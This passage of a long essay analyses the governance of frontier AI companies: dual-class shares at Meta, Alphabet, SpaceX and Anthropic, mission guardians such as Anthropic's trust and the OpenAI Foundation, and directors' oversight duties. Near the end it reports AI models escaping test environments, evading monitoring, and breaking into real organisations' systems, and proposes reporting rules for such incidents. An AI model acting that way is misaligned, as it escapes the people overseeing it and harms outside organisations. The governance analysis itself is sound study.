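Meta is close to the textbook case. Its filings for 2025 show roughly 2.2 billion shares with one vote each and 340 million with ten. Mark Zuckerberg owned nearly all of the ten-vote shares, which gave him about 13.4% of the equity and, by the formula, 61% of the votes. Webull, an investment platform, puts his voting control at about 60%.

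Zuckerberg also faced a conflict between giving away shares and keeping control. In December 2015 he promised to give away 99% of his Facebook shares over his lifetime. The company then proposed issuing new non-voting shares to all shareholders, so that he could give those away and keep his voting shares. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial. Anthropic's founders dealt with the same problem before the public bought any shares, so buyers in the offering can't complain that the rules changed afterwards.

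Non-voting stock can reduce the fraction of a company's shares needed to hold a majority of votes, as it does at Alphabet. Alphabet has one-vote shares, ten-vote shares and non-voting shares, which make up nearly half the total. In its 2025 filings, Larry Page and Sergey Brin had slightly more than half the votes. Their ten-vote shares came to only about 6% of all Alphabet's shares, below the 9.1% they would have needed for a majority without the non-voting class. (They also own non-voting shares, so their financial stake is larger.) Google DeepMind has no public shareholders of its own, so an outsider who wants to influence it by voting has to do so as an Alphabet shareholder.

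According to the pension fund overseers, Elon Musk holds 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of the voting control. On those figures, his average share would carry about five times as many votes as everyone else's. If all of his shares had ten votes and all the others had one, he would have 88% of the votes. The actual figure is probably lower because other insiders also hold high-vote shares, or because some of Musk's are ordinary ones. The company's own filing put his control at 85.1%, but that was before the listing, when there were fewer outside shareholders.

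Musk can win any general vote at SpaceX, and Zuckerberg can do the same at Meta. But Musk would bear 42 cents of every dollar that a cautious decision cost his company, while Zuckerberg would bear about 13 cents. On financial incentives alone, Musk has more reason than Zuckerberg to avoid decisions that hurt his company, including reckless ones it would have to pay for. He also has more to lose from safety measures that protect only outsiders.

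These structures also end differently. At Meta and Alphabet, high-vote shares generally lose their extra votes when the holder sells them. The extra votes have no fixed end date, so a founder who never sells can keep control for life. Anthropic's Class F ends when a group departs, so one founder's retirement or death would not end it.

### Shareholder votes on AI risk

Shareholders of American public companies can put proposals to the annual meeting. Most are requests, which the board may ignore even if they pass. In 2024, investors asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information. Both boards opposed the proposals, which received about 17% of the votes at Meta and 18% at Alphabet, by the companies' counts.

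Those figures are a poor measure of what outside investors thought, because the founders cast so many of the votes. If insiders hold a fraction w of the votes and all vote against, and a fraction p of all votes is in favour, then support among everyone else is p/(1 − w).

Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes, so if everybody voted, outside support was at least 17/39, or 44%. If a fifth of the other votes went unused, his share of the votes cast rises to 66% and outside support to 50%. For Alphabet, where the founders had 52% of the votes, the same calculation gives outside support of 38% if everybody voted and 42% if a fifth of the other votes went unused. For comparison, at Apple, which has no high-vote shares, 37.5% of the votes supported a proposal earlier in 2024 for a report on its use of AI.

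Outside investors at Meta were roughly evenly divided, although the published result looked like a landslide. At Anthropic, a proposal would fail if the founders opposed it, even if all other Class A shareholders voted for it.

However, the proposals asked only for reports, which would have given investors more information but no control, and they covered only false information, which is one of many dangers of AI. Nobody knows whether the reports would have changed how either company built its models. In a story carried by Ya Libnan, Reuters reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised such issues at annual meetings. Listening to those shareholders might have saved Meta money and spared some children harm, though their proposals may have been too vague to prevent anything.

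### Insulation and entrenchment

The argument for giving founders a secure majority is that they can stop the amoral drift Hart and Zingales describe by turning the polluting bidder away. They can also ignore a hedge fund that wants earlier launches, and spend money on tests that won't pay off for years. Anthropic told investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests.

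Anthropic's filing also gives examples of restraint. The company restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model particularly good at hacking, and chose not to develop image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety. These choices are better evidence than a statement of intent, but Anthropic made both before the Class F share existed, so they can't show that its founders needed the share.

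Critics call the same security "entrenchment". Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that it tends to get worse with time. A founder who was the best person to lead a young company may not be the best twenty years later, when its business has changed. By then she has probably also sold shares, so she bears less of the cost of her own mistakes. In AI, where a company's products can change completely in two years, a founder could stop being the best leader much sooner.

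A founder who can ignore shareholders pushing for recklessness can also ignore those who want more caution, as the Meta vote suggests. Secure control helps people outside the company only if the founder cares about them more than the average investor does, and share terms can't guarantee that.

Investors have increasingly accepted these structures. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to Jay Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg reports. Across all industries, 41% of new listings did, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

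Economists have mostly studied how dual-class shares affect shareholders. In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled a list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders had on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the claim on profits. Because the two differed, the researchers could estimate the effect of each. Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more votes.

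It's hard to tell whether having two share classes affects a company's value, since founders of unusual companies may be the ones who insist on extra votes. The researchers therefore also predicted which companies would have two classes from facts that should have little direct effect on value, such as whether the company's name included a person's name. The resulting estimates were similar but statistically weaker.

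Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their financial claim widened, chief executives earned more and companies more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Investors also valued each dollar of the company's cash less, apparently because they expected managers to waste some of it.

The gap in the first of these studies averaged about 20 percentage points. For Anthropic's founders it is 38 points, counting only their Class F votes, and would be 48 after the pledge. For Zuckerberg it is about 47. If the pattern holds for gaps this large, outside shareholders in these companies should expect the gap to cost them money. However, the studies cover an earlier generation of companies, most of which had nothing like Anthropic's trust.

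*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compares dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from the time of listing. The dual-class companies were worth more at first, but the advantage disappeared within a decade. This fits the idea that investors value a founder's vision while it is new. Ritter found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks over their first three years, but the disappearing advantage makes that finding less reassuring about later years.

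All four sets of figures measure value to shareholders, not safety. If Anthropic's founders shelved a profitable model because it was dangerous, and the benefit went to other people, shareholders would lose money, and the researchers would measure that loss in the same way as one from a foolish acquisition. Evidence that founders with secure control cost investors money therefore doesn't show whether they are good, bad or irrelevant for everyone else.

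The usual remedy for entrenchment, which Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend, is for extra votes to expire after a set period unless shareholders unconnected with the founder agree to extend them. In an ordinary company, this lets the people harmed by entrenchment decide whether it continues. The remedy needs care in an AI company, where investors would be judging a founder whose extra votes may be valuable precisely because she sometimes acts against their interests. A company could instead ask its mission guardian to approve the extension, provided that the founders had no part in choosing the guardian.

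## Giving control to people with no financial stake

Founders and investors both lose money when a release is delayed. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore given power over their boards to mission guardians, whose job is to put the company's purpose above its profit. Anyone setting up a group of guardians must settle who appoints them, what they may decide, how they get information about the company, who pays them and who can remove them.

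### Who picks them

Guardians may defer to whoever picked them, whether founders or investors. Both companies avoid this problem by letting guardians elect their own successors. But the guardians then answer only to themselves, which is why Fried and Reiter (2026) call them "agents without principals" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

OpenAI's guardians are the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, who appoint every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and have mostly appointed themselves. In the spring of 2026, Fried and Reiter found that all but one of them also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's terms with the attorneys general required at least two Foundation directors to sit outside that board within a year of the restructuring, and Paul Christiano became the second in September. The other nine Foundation directors sit on both boards. The Foundation's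 board would need six of its eleven votes to overrule the company's, and at least four would have to come from directors who sit on both.

Anthropic's board chose the first five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, including Christiano, in 2023. Since then, the trustees have elected new members for one-year terms, in consultation with Anthropic. Of the original five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October 2026. Lichtenberg lists the other three trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had just joined.

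Consultation gives Anthropic a chance to object to a candidate, and one-year terms let the other trustees quietly decline to reappoint a colleague who makes trouble. Neither company lets an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, fill a seat. Letting one do so would make the guardians more independent, though an academy might know less about who would be good at the job.

### What they may decide

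The OpenAI Foundation has had four main powers since October 2025:

- It appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them.
- It can veto major transactions.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can block company actions that relate to safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The company's charter tells directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions.

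The veto lets a body that can already replace the whole board stop one transaction and leave the directors in place. Replacing a board is slow and public, and new directors might also approve the deal. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Elon Musk as a buyer, they would have had to accept his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse such an offer, and a guardian with a veto can refuse it for them.

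The committee's power is similarly narrow, since it can stop a single model without dismissing anybody. The committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company's board. Its chair at the time of the restructuring, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director without a seat on that board.

The charter clause restricts the reasons directors can use to justify a decision. If Larkfield had such a clause, its director couldn't defend a launch by pointing out that a delay would cost shareholders 5%. He could still argue that launching serves the mission, perhaps because the revenue pays for safety research or because a less careful competitor would otherwise launch first. The clause therefore rules out the crudest argument for a risky release, but directors may find the remaining arguments the most persuasive.

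The main power of Anthropic's trust is to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how this power would grow as time passed and the company raised money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) gives the original schedule, under which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The charter set the last step for 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

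Anthropic had raised well over $6 billion by late 2024, but the trust was slow to get its majority. The board grew to seven seats, and by one count the trust's appointees would have filled all four of the trust's seats once Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined in April 2026. Jay Kreps, the first director the trust had elected, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. The trust's appointees therefore held a majority for only about a month between April and early October, though the trust could have elected a replacement.

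The trustees can't set strategy, according to Popular AI's account of the filing. They can advise or replace a director, but they can't tell her how to vote, because she owes her duties to the company. Anthropic's closest counterpart to OpenAI's committee is its board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL. Both appear to be the trust's appointees. To stop a release, the trustees would need directors who already agreed with them, or enough time to appoint some who did.

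### How they learn what is going on

OpenAI's overlapping boards have the advantage of keeping the Foundation informed. Nine of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company, so they read its board papers and know what its board knows. If the Foundation's directors were all outsiders, they would be freer to object, but they would depend on the company for information. Kolter and Christiano can observe the company's board without sitting on it, which looks like an attempt to combine independence with access to information. The Foundation hasn't tested this arrangement much, since only two people have it.

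Anthropic's trustees have less direct control because they act through the directors they choose. The company has to warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the shares. The charter in force in 2024 required five calendar days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the voting power. In that time the trustees would have to understand the deal, agree that it was bad, persuade their directors or replace them, and get the board to act. Five days would be enough if the trustees had expected the deal, but probably not otherwise.

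These examples concern sales and transfers, so the trustees would have to learn of a failed safety test in some other way, such as from the directors they appointed or while advising the company's leaders. At Larkfield, a trust with only this right to notice would have known no more about the 9 bad trials than the director did.

### Who pays them

Paying guardians in shares would give them the financial interest they are supposed to lack. Paying them for results is also hard, because nobody can measure how much a company has benefited humanity in a given year. Experts quoted by ABC News make a similar complaint about Anthropic, saying it has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own public benefit. That leaves paying guardians a fixed fee or nothing, and relying on their conscience and reputation. Whoever designs the arrangement can at least keep the company's executives from setting the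 fee or deciding whether to renew it, and can give guardians a budget for their own technical advisers.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. The OpenAI Foundation has a $167 billion stake in OpenAI, so a decision that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the Foundation about $8 billion. None of that money would have gone to the directors personally, but a conscientious director might weigh the medical research it could have funded against a danger that seems small and uncertain. The charter clause stops the company's directors from considering shareholders' profits in a safety decision, but they could more easily mistake a charity's future grants for the mission.

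Before listing, Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its own charitable fund, the Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. At the $85 share price from the day after trading began, they were worth about $72 billion. If the trustees were responsible for spending that money, they would have much the same conflict of interest as the Foundation's directors, so a designer who wants guardians to be indifferent to the share price should give that job to someone else.

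### Who can remove them

Nobody outside the OpenAI Foundation can remove its directors except the authorities that regulate charities. Outside shareholders have a limited right to remove directors of the operating company, but the Foundation fills every seat, so it might replace one cautious director with another. The right may help against a dishonest or ineffective director, but it doesn't let investors change what the Foundation's directors want.

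Anthropic's designers added an override through which a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They call it a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Anthropic explained in 2023 that the required majority would rise as the trust's powers grew, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. The charter that outsiders obtained in 2024 contained stockholder thresholds of 75% and 85%.

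That charter also required 75% of the board to approve any amendment to the trust's rights. This meant four votes on a board of five or six on a board of seven, so two directors could block a change. Once the trust had elected two loyal directors, stockholders couldn't have amended its rights without its cooperation. In the charter of September 2026, loops found no clause that let stockholders override the trust, and converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. loops concluded that any way to override the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Four days before the company filed to go public, a Wall Street Journal article, carried in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), made the same complaint about undisclosed terms.

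### What Anthropic's listing changed

The listing did not change the trust's formal power over the board. The filing also contains a plan for what happens if the trust's share passes to another holder or ceases to exist, which Anthropic said would keep its flexibility if circumstances change. KSL reports that directors would have to follow the public benefit provisions even under an owner with no commitment to the mission.

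The bigger change is in who could use an override. The founders now have about 57% of general votes, counting both their special and ordinary shares. If an override needs 75% or 85% of general votes, outside investors can't reach either figure even together. The founders could reach 75% with the support of about two-fifths of the other votes, or 85% with about two-thirds.

If instead only the ordinary voting shares, Class A, counted, the founders would have at least 14.5% of the votes. To win a vote against the trust without a founder's help, investors would need almost all the other shares at the 85% threshold, and 88% of them at the 75% threshold. Even 88% would be very hard to reach in a public company, where many small shareholders never vote.

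The old thresholds may no longer apply. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, the power to overrule it has passed from the investors to the founders and employees. Fried and Reiter's account of guardians whom investors can dismiss was written in May and fits the company as it was then. Public shareholders who dislike the trust now need the founders' support. A founder who dislikes it can overrule it much more easily, which is worrying if one of the trust's purposes is to check the founders.

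### The argument that guardians do too little

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* and Weiss both expect people who control a company without a financial stake in it to yield to pressure. Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could protect a clean company by entrenching a board like that of a charitable foundation. *Amoral Drift* argues that such a board would still face pressure from the superstakeholders, and Weiss argues that it would often lack the expertise and leverage to resist the founders.

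The current trustees partly fit this description. They have run large organisations and advised governments, but none of them is mainly an AI researcher, and only the longest-serving was there for the trust's early years. But eminent people have leverage beyond their formal rights. If a former chairman of the Federal Reserve resigned and explained that Anthropic had ignored a danger, the company's customers and regulators would notice, whereas an unknown trustee's resignation would have much less effect.

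The company's need for money can also put pressure on trustees. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. If the company must raise more cash in a given year, a trustee who wants to stop a profitable release has to consider whether the company can afford to go without it. Weiss expects this pressure, which can arise without anyone making a threat.

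Weiss also argues that unusual structures may deter the capital and talent that AI companies need. This prediction has fared badly so far. Investors have put large sums into both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters reported an expected value of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic before its listing. But their willingness to invest may cast doubt on the guardians' effectiveness, because one reason to pay full price for such a company is the belief that its guardians will never make a decision that costs investors much money.

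The best evidence of guardians' influence would be a list of decisions they changed, but no such list is public. The trust's visible acts have been appointments. The trustees may be passive, or executives may have dropped risky plans early because they expected the directors the trustees appointed to object.

### The argument that they do too much

Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may be too weak, but they think people have overlooked the opposite danger. A guardian whom nobody can fire, and who loses nothing when the company suffers, may do great damage and bring about the opposite of what she wanted. They call this combination "double trouble". Their main example comes from the ice cream industry.

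When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the company's progressive character. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors elected one another, and only they could remove each other. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and brand integrity, and could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that mission or integrity. They also directed the company's charitable giving.

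For about twenty years the two sides kept their arguments private. In 2008, according to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever dropped the plan when the directors objected that it would devastate the local economy.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the businessman who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because he also sold it in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. The board wanted to end the licence, and Unilever opposed this. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel in some other way, and the board told a television network that it had not approved the sentence.

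The directors' attempt to end sales in the territories prompted boycotts by people who opposed it. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the board and Unilever went to court. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, so the directors' attempt ended up giving him a permanent right to sell in the territories. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and at the end of that year Ben & Jerry's removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and introduced term limits.

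Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back. In their account, the attempt nearly wiped out the investors, forced out most of the directors, and led some of the most safety-minded researchers to leave and start competitors. They argue that the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk, because investors still cannot dismiss the Foundation.

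### How much three cases can show

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians could override investors whose interests sharply conflicted with the mission. They leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, where mission bodies have control but there are no outside investors to override. They also leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundations want roughly what investors want. These exclusions are reasonable, but they reduce a fairly large group of companies to three. In two of those three, investors couldn't remove the guardians, and both arrangements broke down.

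Two failures in two cases are not conclusive. If such arrangements broke down only a third of the time, both would still fail one time in nine. The record looks better when measured in years, since the two arrangements ran for a combined total of about 25 years before their crises. Outsiders also hear about failures more readily than successes. By the board's account, the Waterbury factory was a quiet success, and it appears in Fried and Reiter's story because the board described it in a lawsuit fourteen years later. Without the later crisis, few people outside the company would know that the directors had acted.

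The size of the damage is uncertain too. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute and that its chief executive resigned. But Unilever also angered many investors in those years with a failed bid for GSK's consumer health business, so the dispute can't explain all of the damage. (The paper discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers.) At OpenAI, it is hard to know whether the failed dismissal made the world less safe. Researchers who had concerns left, and the companies they founded may be more careful than OpenAI or may only add to the race.

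Both sides cite Altman's dismissal and return. The Harvard chapter treats his return as evidence that guardians are too weak, because employees and Microsoft reversed the directors' decision within days. Fried and Reiter treat his dismissal as evidence that guardians are too dangerous. They can both be right, since the directors had enough power to dismiss Altman but not enough to keep him out. Similarly, Ben & Jerry's directors could announce the end of a licence but couldn't stop Unilever from bypassing them. In both cases the guardians got the opposite of what they wanted because they lost, so these cases are at least as consistent with giving guardians more power as with giving them less.

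It also suggests giving them a less drastic power than firing the CEO, the main one OpenAI's directors had in 2023. A committee that can delay a single model for a month can take a smaller step first, which makes it more likely to act and less likely to wreck the company. But narrow powers need clear boundaries. Ben & Jerry's founding documents described the social mission as nonpartisan and let it evolve as long as it stayed consistent with its history. The directors thought the licence fell within that mission, while Fried and Reiter think it plainly didn't. OpenAI's charter doesn't define "safety and security", so the first time the committee blocks something expensive, the company may well dispute whether the decision was about safety.

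Even guardians who act well might achieve little alone. Fried and Reiter argue that if one company gives up a profitable product for the public's sake, competitors without guardians will rush to sell it. That is probably true of a product many companies can build, but less true of the world's most capable model, because if the leading company delays its release, some time will pass before anyone else can release an equivalent.

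### Whether an override cures the problem

Fried and Reiter recommend protecting investors with a kill switch that lets them dismiss the guardians. They acknowledge that guardians who know they can be dismissed will be less willing to harm investors, and therefore less willing to do their job.

Few Larkfield shareholders would organise a vote over a three-month delay that cost them 5%, but nearly all would if guardians permanently cancelled a product worth 60% of the company. Shareholders are therefore most likely to use an override when the guardians' decision costs them the most. A ban that prevents a catastrophe may cost them as much as a foolish one. Unless the catastrophe would also ruin the company, they have no financial reason to distinguish between the two, so the override removes good guardians as well as bad ones.

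A high voting threshold for removing the guardians reduces this problem but does not solve it. At 85%, holders of a little more than 15% of the votes can block a removal, which helps if at least one large holder cares about the mission. Giving the power of removal to founders and employees changes which guardians are at risk. Founders and employees may care more than investors do about why the guardians stopped a release, and may understand the evidence better. But stopping a release also makes their own work and shares less valuable, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff quickly united behind their chief executive.

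Having no override is also risky. Unilever had no formal way to dismiss the independent directors, so it worked around them, first by handing the Israeli business to the licensee and then by spinning off all its ice cream brands into a separate company. An owner with no override will look for another way around the guardians, and may find one that permanently destroys their power. A written override at least specifies in advance what the owner must do to remove them.

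A designer could get more of the benefit by separating the power to dismiss trustees from the power to abolish their office, which Anthropic's switch combined. A supermajority of shareholders could remove trustees it thought reckless, while an outside body picked their replacements and the trust kept all its powers. If a halted release also stayed halted until the new trustees had seen the evidence, investors couldn't use the vote just to get a model released, but they could still remove a trustee with an obsession. Neither company has tried this, and investors might pay less for shares with such terms.

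## Getting safety facts to the board

No director, whether appointed by founders, investors or a trust, can oversee safety without knowing what the company's tests found. Larkfield's director voted for release after reading "testing complete". Under Delaware law he had the right to ask for the results, but he probably breached no duty by not asking.

### The right to ask and the right to rely

Delaware's corporation statute lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. Shareholders have a narrower right. If the company refuses a director's request, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to order access, and the company must prove that the purpose is improper. Larkfield's director could therefore have demanded all 200 transcripts before Thursday's vote, but he would first have needed some reason to think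 they were worth reading.

The same statute lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees, board committees and outside experts without checking them, as long as they reasonably believe that the matter is within the person's competence and the company chose that person with care. Boards need this rule because directors can't rerun the company's tests. It also means a vague, reassuring report protects a director until he has reason to doubt it. If the engineer had told him about the 9 bad trials, he could no longer have relied on "testing complete".

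OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. SpaceX reincorporated in Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs its directors.

### The duty to set up a reporting system

Directors also have to make some effort to ensure that bad news reaches them. This duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* decision, about a healthcare company whose unlawful payments to doctors had cost it roughly $250 million. Under the test as later courts state it, shareholders must show either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, so showing that directors were careless isn't enough.

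For two decades such claims almost always failed. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The court treated food safety as "mission critical", and judges have since applied its reasoning to a drug company's compliance with federal rules, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*.

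### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, so any money they won would go to Boeing. According to The D&O Diary (2021), they alleged that the board did not oversee safety before the first crash, then ignored warning signs before the second.

According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. The directors had no regular time for discussing safety and hadn't told managers which safety problems to report, so the board heard mostly about production, costs and sales. Employees who worried about safety had no way to raise their concerns with the board.

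The first crash should have changed this. According to the shareholders, the directors held their first call about the crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The chief executive assured them that the aircraft was safe, and they didn't seek outside evidence. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they decided to delay any investigation of their own until regulators had finished.

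In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the main claims against the directors. At that stage she had to assume the alleged facts were true. Bad faith is usually the hardest element to establish, but she found that the allegations showed it directly rather than by inference, which lawyers at Kramer Levin thought striking. One reason for her finding was that directors had publicly described safety oversight they hadn't carried out, which suggested they knew what they should have been doing.

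The shareholders had inspected Boeing's internal records before suing, so Zurn could infer from the lack of safety discussions in the minutes that none had taken place. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) therefore urges boards to document their oversight in a form they can show to shareholders.

Officers generally know more than directors, but Vice Chancellor Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings to the board.

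Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether they were liable. Their insurers paid the settlement, which was about 1% of the $20 billion or more that the crashes cost the company. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsman for employees' safety concerns and to add a director with safety experience.

Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee in 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it. The accident shows that a company can make dangerous manufacturing mistakes even when its board has the right structure, though one accident doesn't prove that the committee was useless.

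### What the duty would require of an AI company

A judge would probably consider model safety mission critical for a company whose main product is a frontier model. Under the reasoning in *Boeing*, the company's board would need to make someone responsible for safety, discuss it regularly, tell managers what to report, keep minutes, and respond to warnings.

The duty wouldn't require good tests or a cautious decision. If Larkfield's directors had read about the 9 bad trials, discussed them and released the model anyway, they would probably have met the duty, provided they honestly believed they had good reasons. They would probably also have met it if they had set up a sensible system and a manager had lied to them.

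Even boards that do much less may escape liability. Zurn repeated the courts' description of these claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law", quoted by Mondaq (2021). Shareholders must also show that the company suffered a loss, which may not be possible if outsiders bear most of the harm. And judges are more willing to rule against directors who ignored the law than against those who took a bad business risk, but frontier AI has few of the detailed safety rules that food and aviation have long had.

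California's SB-53 now requires large developers to publish the frameworks they use to manage catastrophic risk, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it's unclear what counts as a violation. Still, directors who never ask whether their company follows its framework are ignoring a legal risk as well as a safety one.

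### Building a reporting line

A company that wants its directors to be well informed has to do more than the law requires. It can start by listing the facts that must reach directors whether or not managers consider them important. The list should avoid words such as "serious", because somebody would have to decide what counts as serious, usually before anyone understands the problem.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts OpenAI's 2026 breakout, in which engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A rule requiring engineers to report serious incidents might not have produced a report in May, but a rule requiring them to report any model that reaches a network it is barred from would have.

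Larkfield could adopt rules like these, with deadlines to suit its size:

| What happened | Who reports it | Deadline | What directors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model got out of its test environment | Head of security | 24 hours | The logs, and a list of outsiders affected |
| A model disabled or evaded its monitoring | Head of safety testing | 3 days, and before any release vote | The number of trials, and the worst transcripts in full |
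| Staff skipped, shortened or replaced a planned test | Internal audit | Before the release vote | The original plan and the reason for the change |
| A manager overruled a written safety objection | The person who objected | Before the decision takes effect | The objection and the manager's written answer |
| Managers want to weaken a published commitment | Chief lawyer | Before the change | The old and new wording side by side |

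Directors shouldn't learn of a critical safety incident later than the state does, so California's law provides a rough upper limit for the deadlines for telling them. It gives large developers 15 days to report such an incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

Too many reports would be as bad as too few, because overloaded directors stop reading. Escapes seem rare enough to report individually. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, or about one for every 35,000 transcripts. Milder faults will be more common, so a monthly count with a few full examples would be enough for those.

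Who reports safety facts to the board matters as much as what they report. Rosenbacke and colleagues want proposals to be challenged before they are decided, by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on their going ahead. They also want a record of decisions made long before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. At Larkfield, nobody recorded the most important decision of the week, which was to leave the 9 trials out of the board papers.

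Reports should go to the chief executive and the board at the same time, so that the chief executive can comment on a report but can't hold it back. The head of safety testing could also meet the independent directors at every board meeting with no other executives in the room. If these meetings are routine, she doesn't have to ask for one, which could look like an accusation. The company should need the board's consent to dismiss her or cut her pay.

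Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a listed American company has had to provide a confidential channel for employees' complaints about the accounts, and it can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Larkfield could write the same duty and power into its bylaws for a safety committee.

### Choosing who checks

Internal auditors check whether the company follows its own rules. They are there all year, know the systems, and can easily find out whether staff ran a required test. However, they are less likely to notice that it was the wrong test, and they work for the company they are checking. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and seven got zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. The scores are based on published commitments,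 so some companies may do more than they have written down.

A board committee with two or three technical staff of its own can ask questions nobody planned for, and its members can use the answers when they vote. In the earlier example, such a committee raised the board's chance of knowing the facts from 0.2 to 0.6 but reduced managers' initiative somewhat. The staff would need access to raw results, because if they read only summaries they would add little to what directors already have.

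Outside assessors have often seen several companies' models, so they can tell when one company's tests are unusually weak. They don't depend on that company for promotion, and they can publish their findings. But they see only what the company agrees to show them, usually for a limited time, and they may not talk to the directors at all.

A company could sensibly use the committee's staff to decide what to investigate, internal audit for routine checks, and outsiders to look for what the other two have missed. If it can afford only one of these, the committee's staff are probably the best choice, because they work for people who can act on what they find. No study has compared the three in AI companies.

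### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

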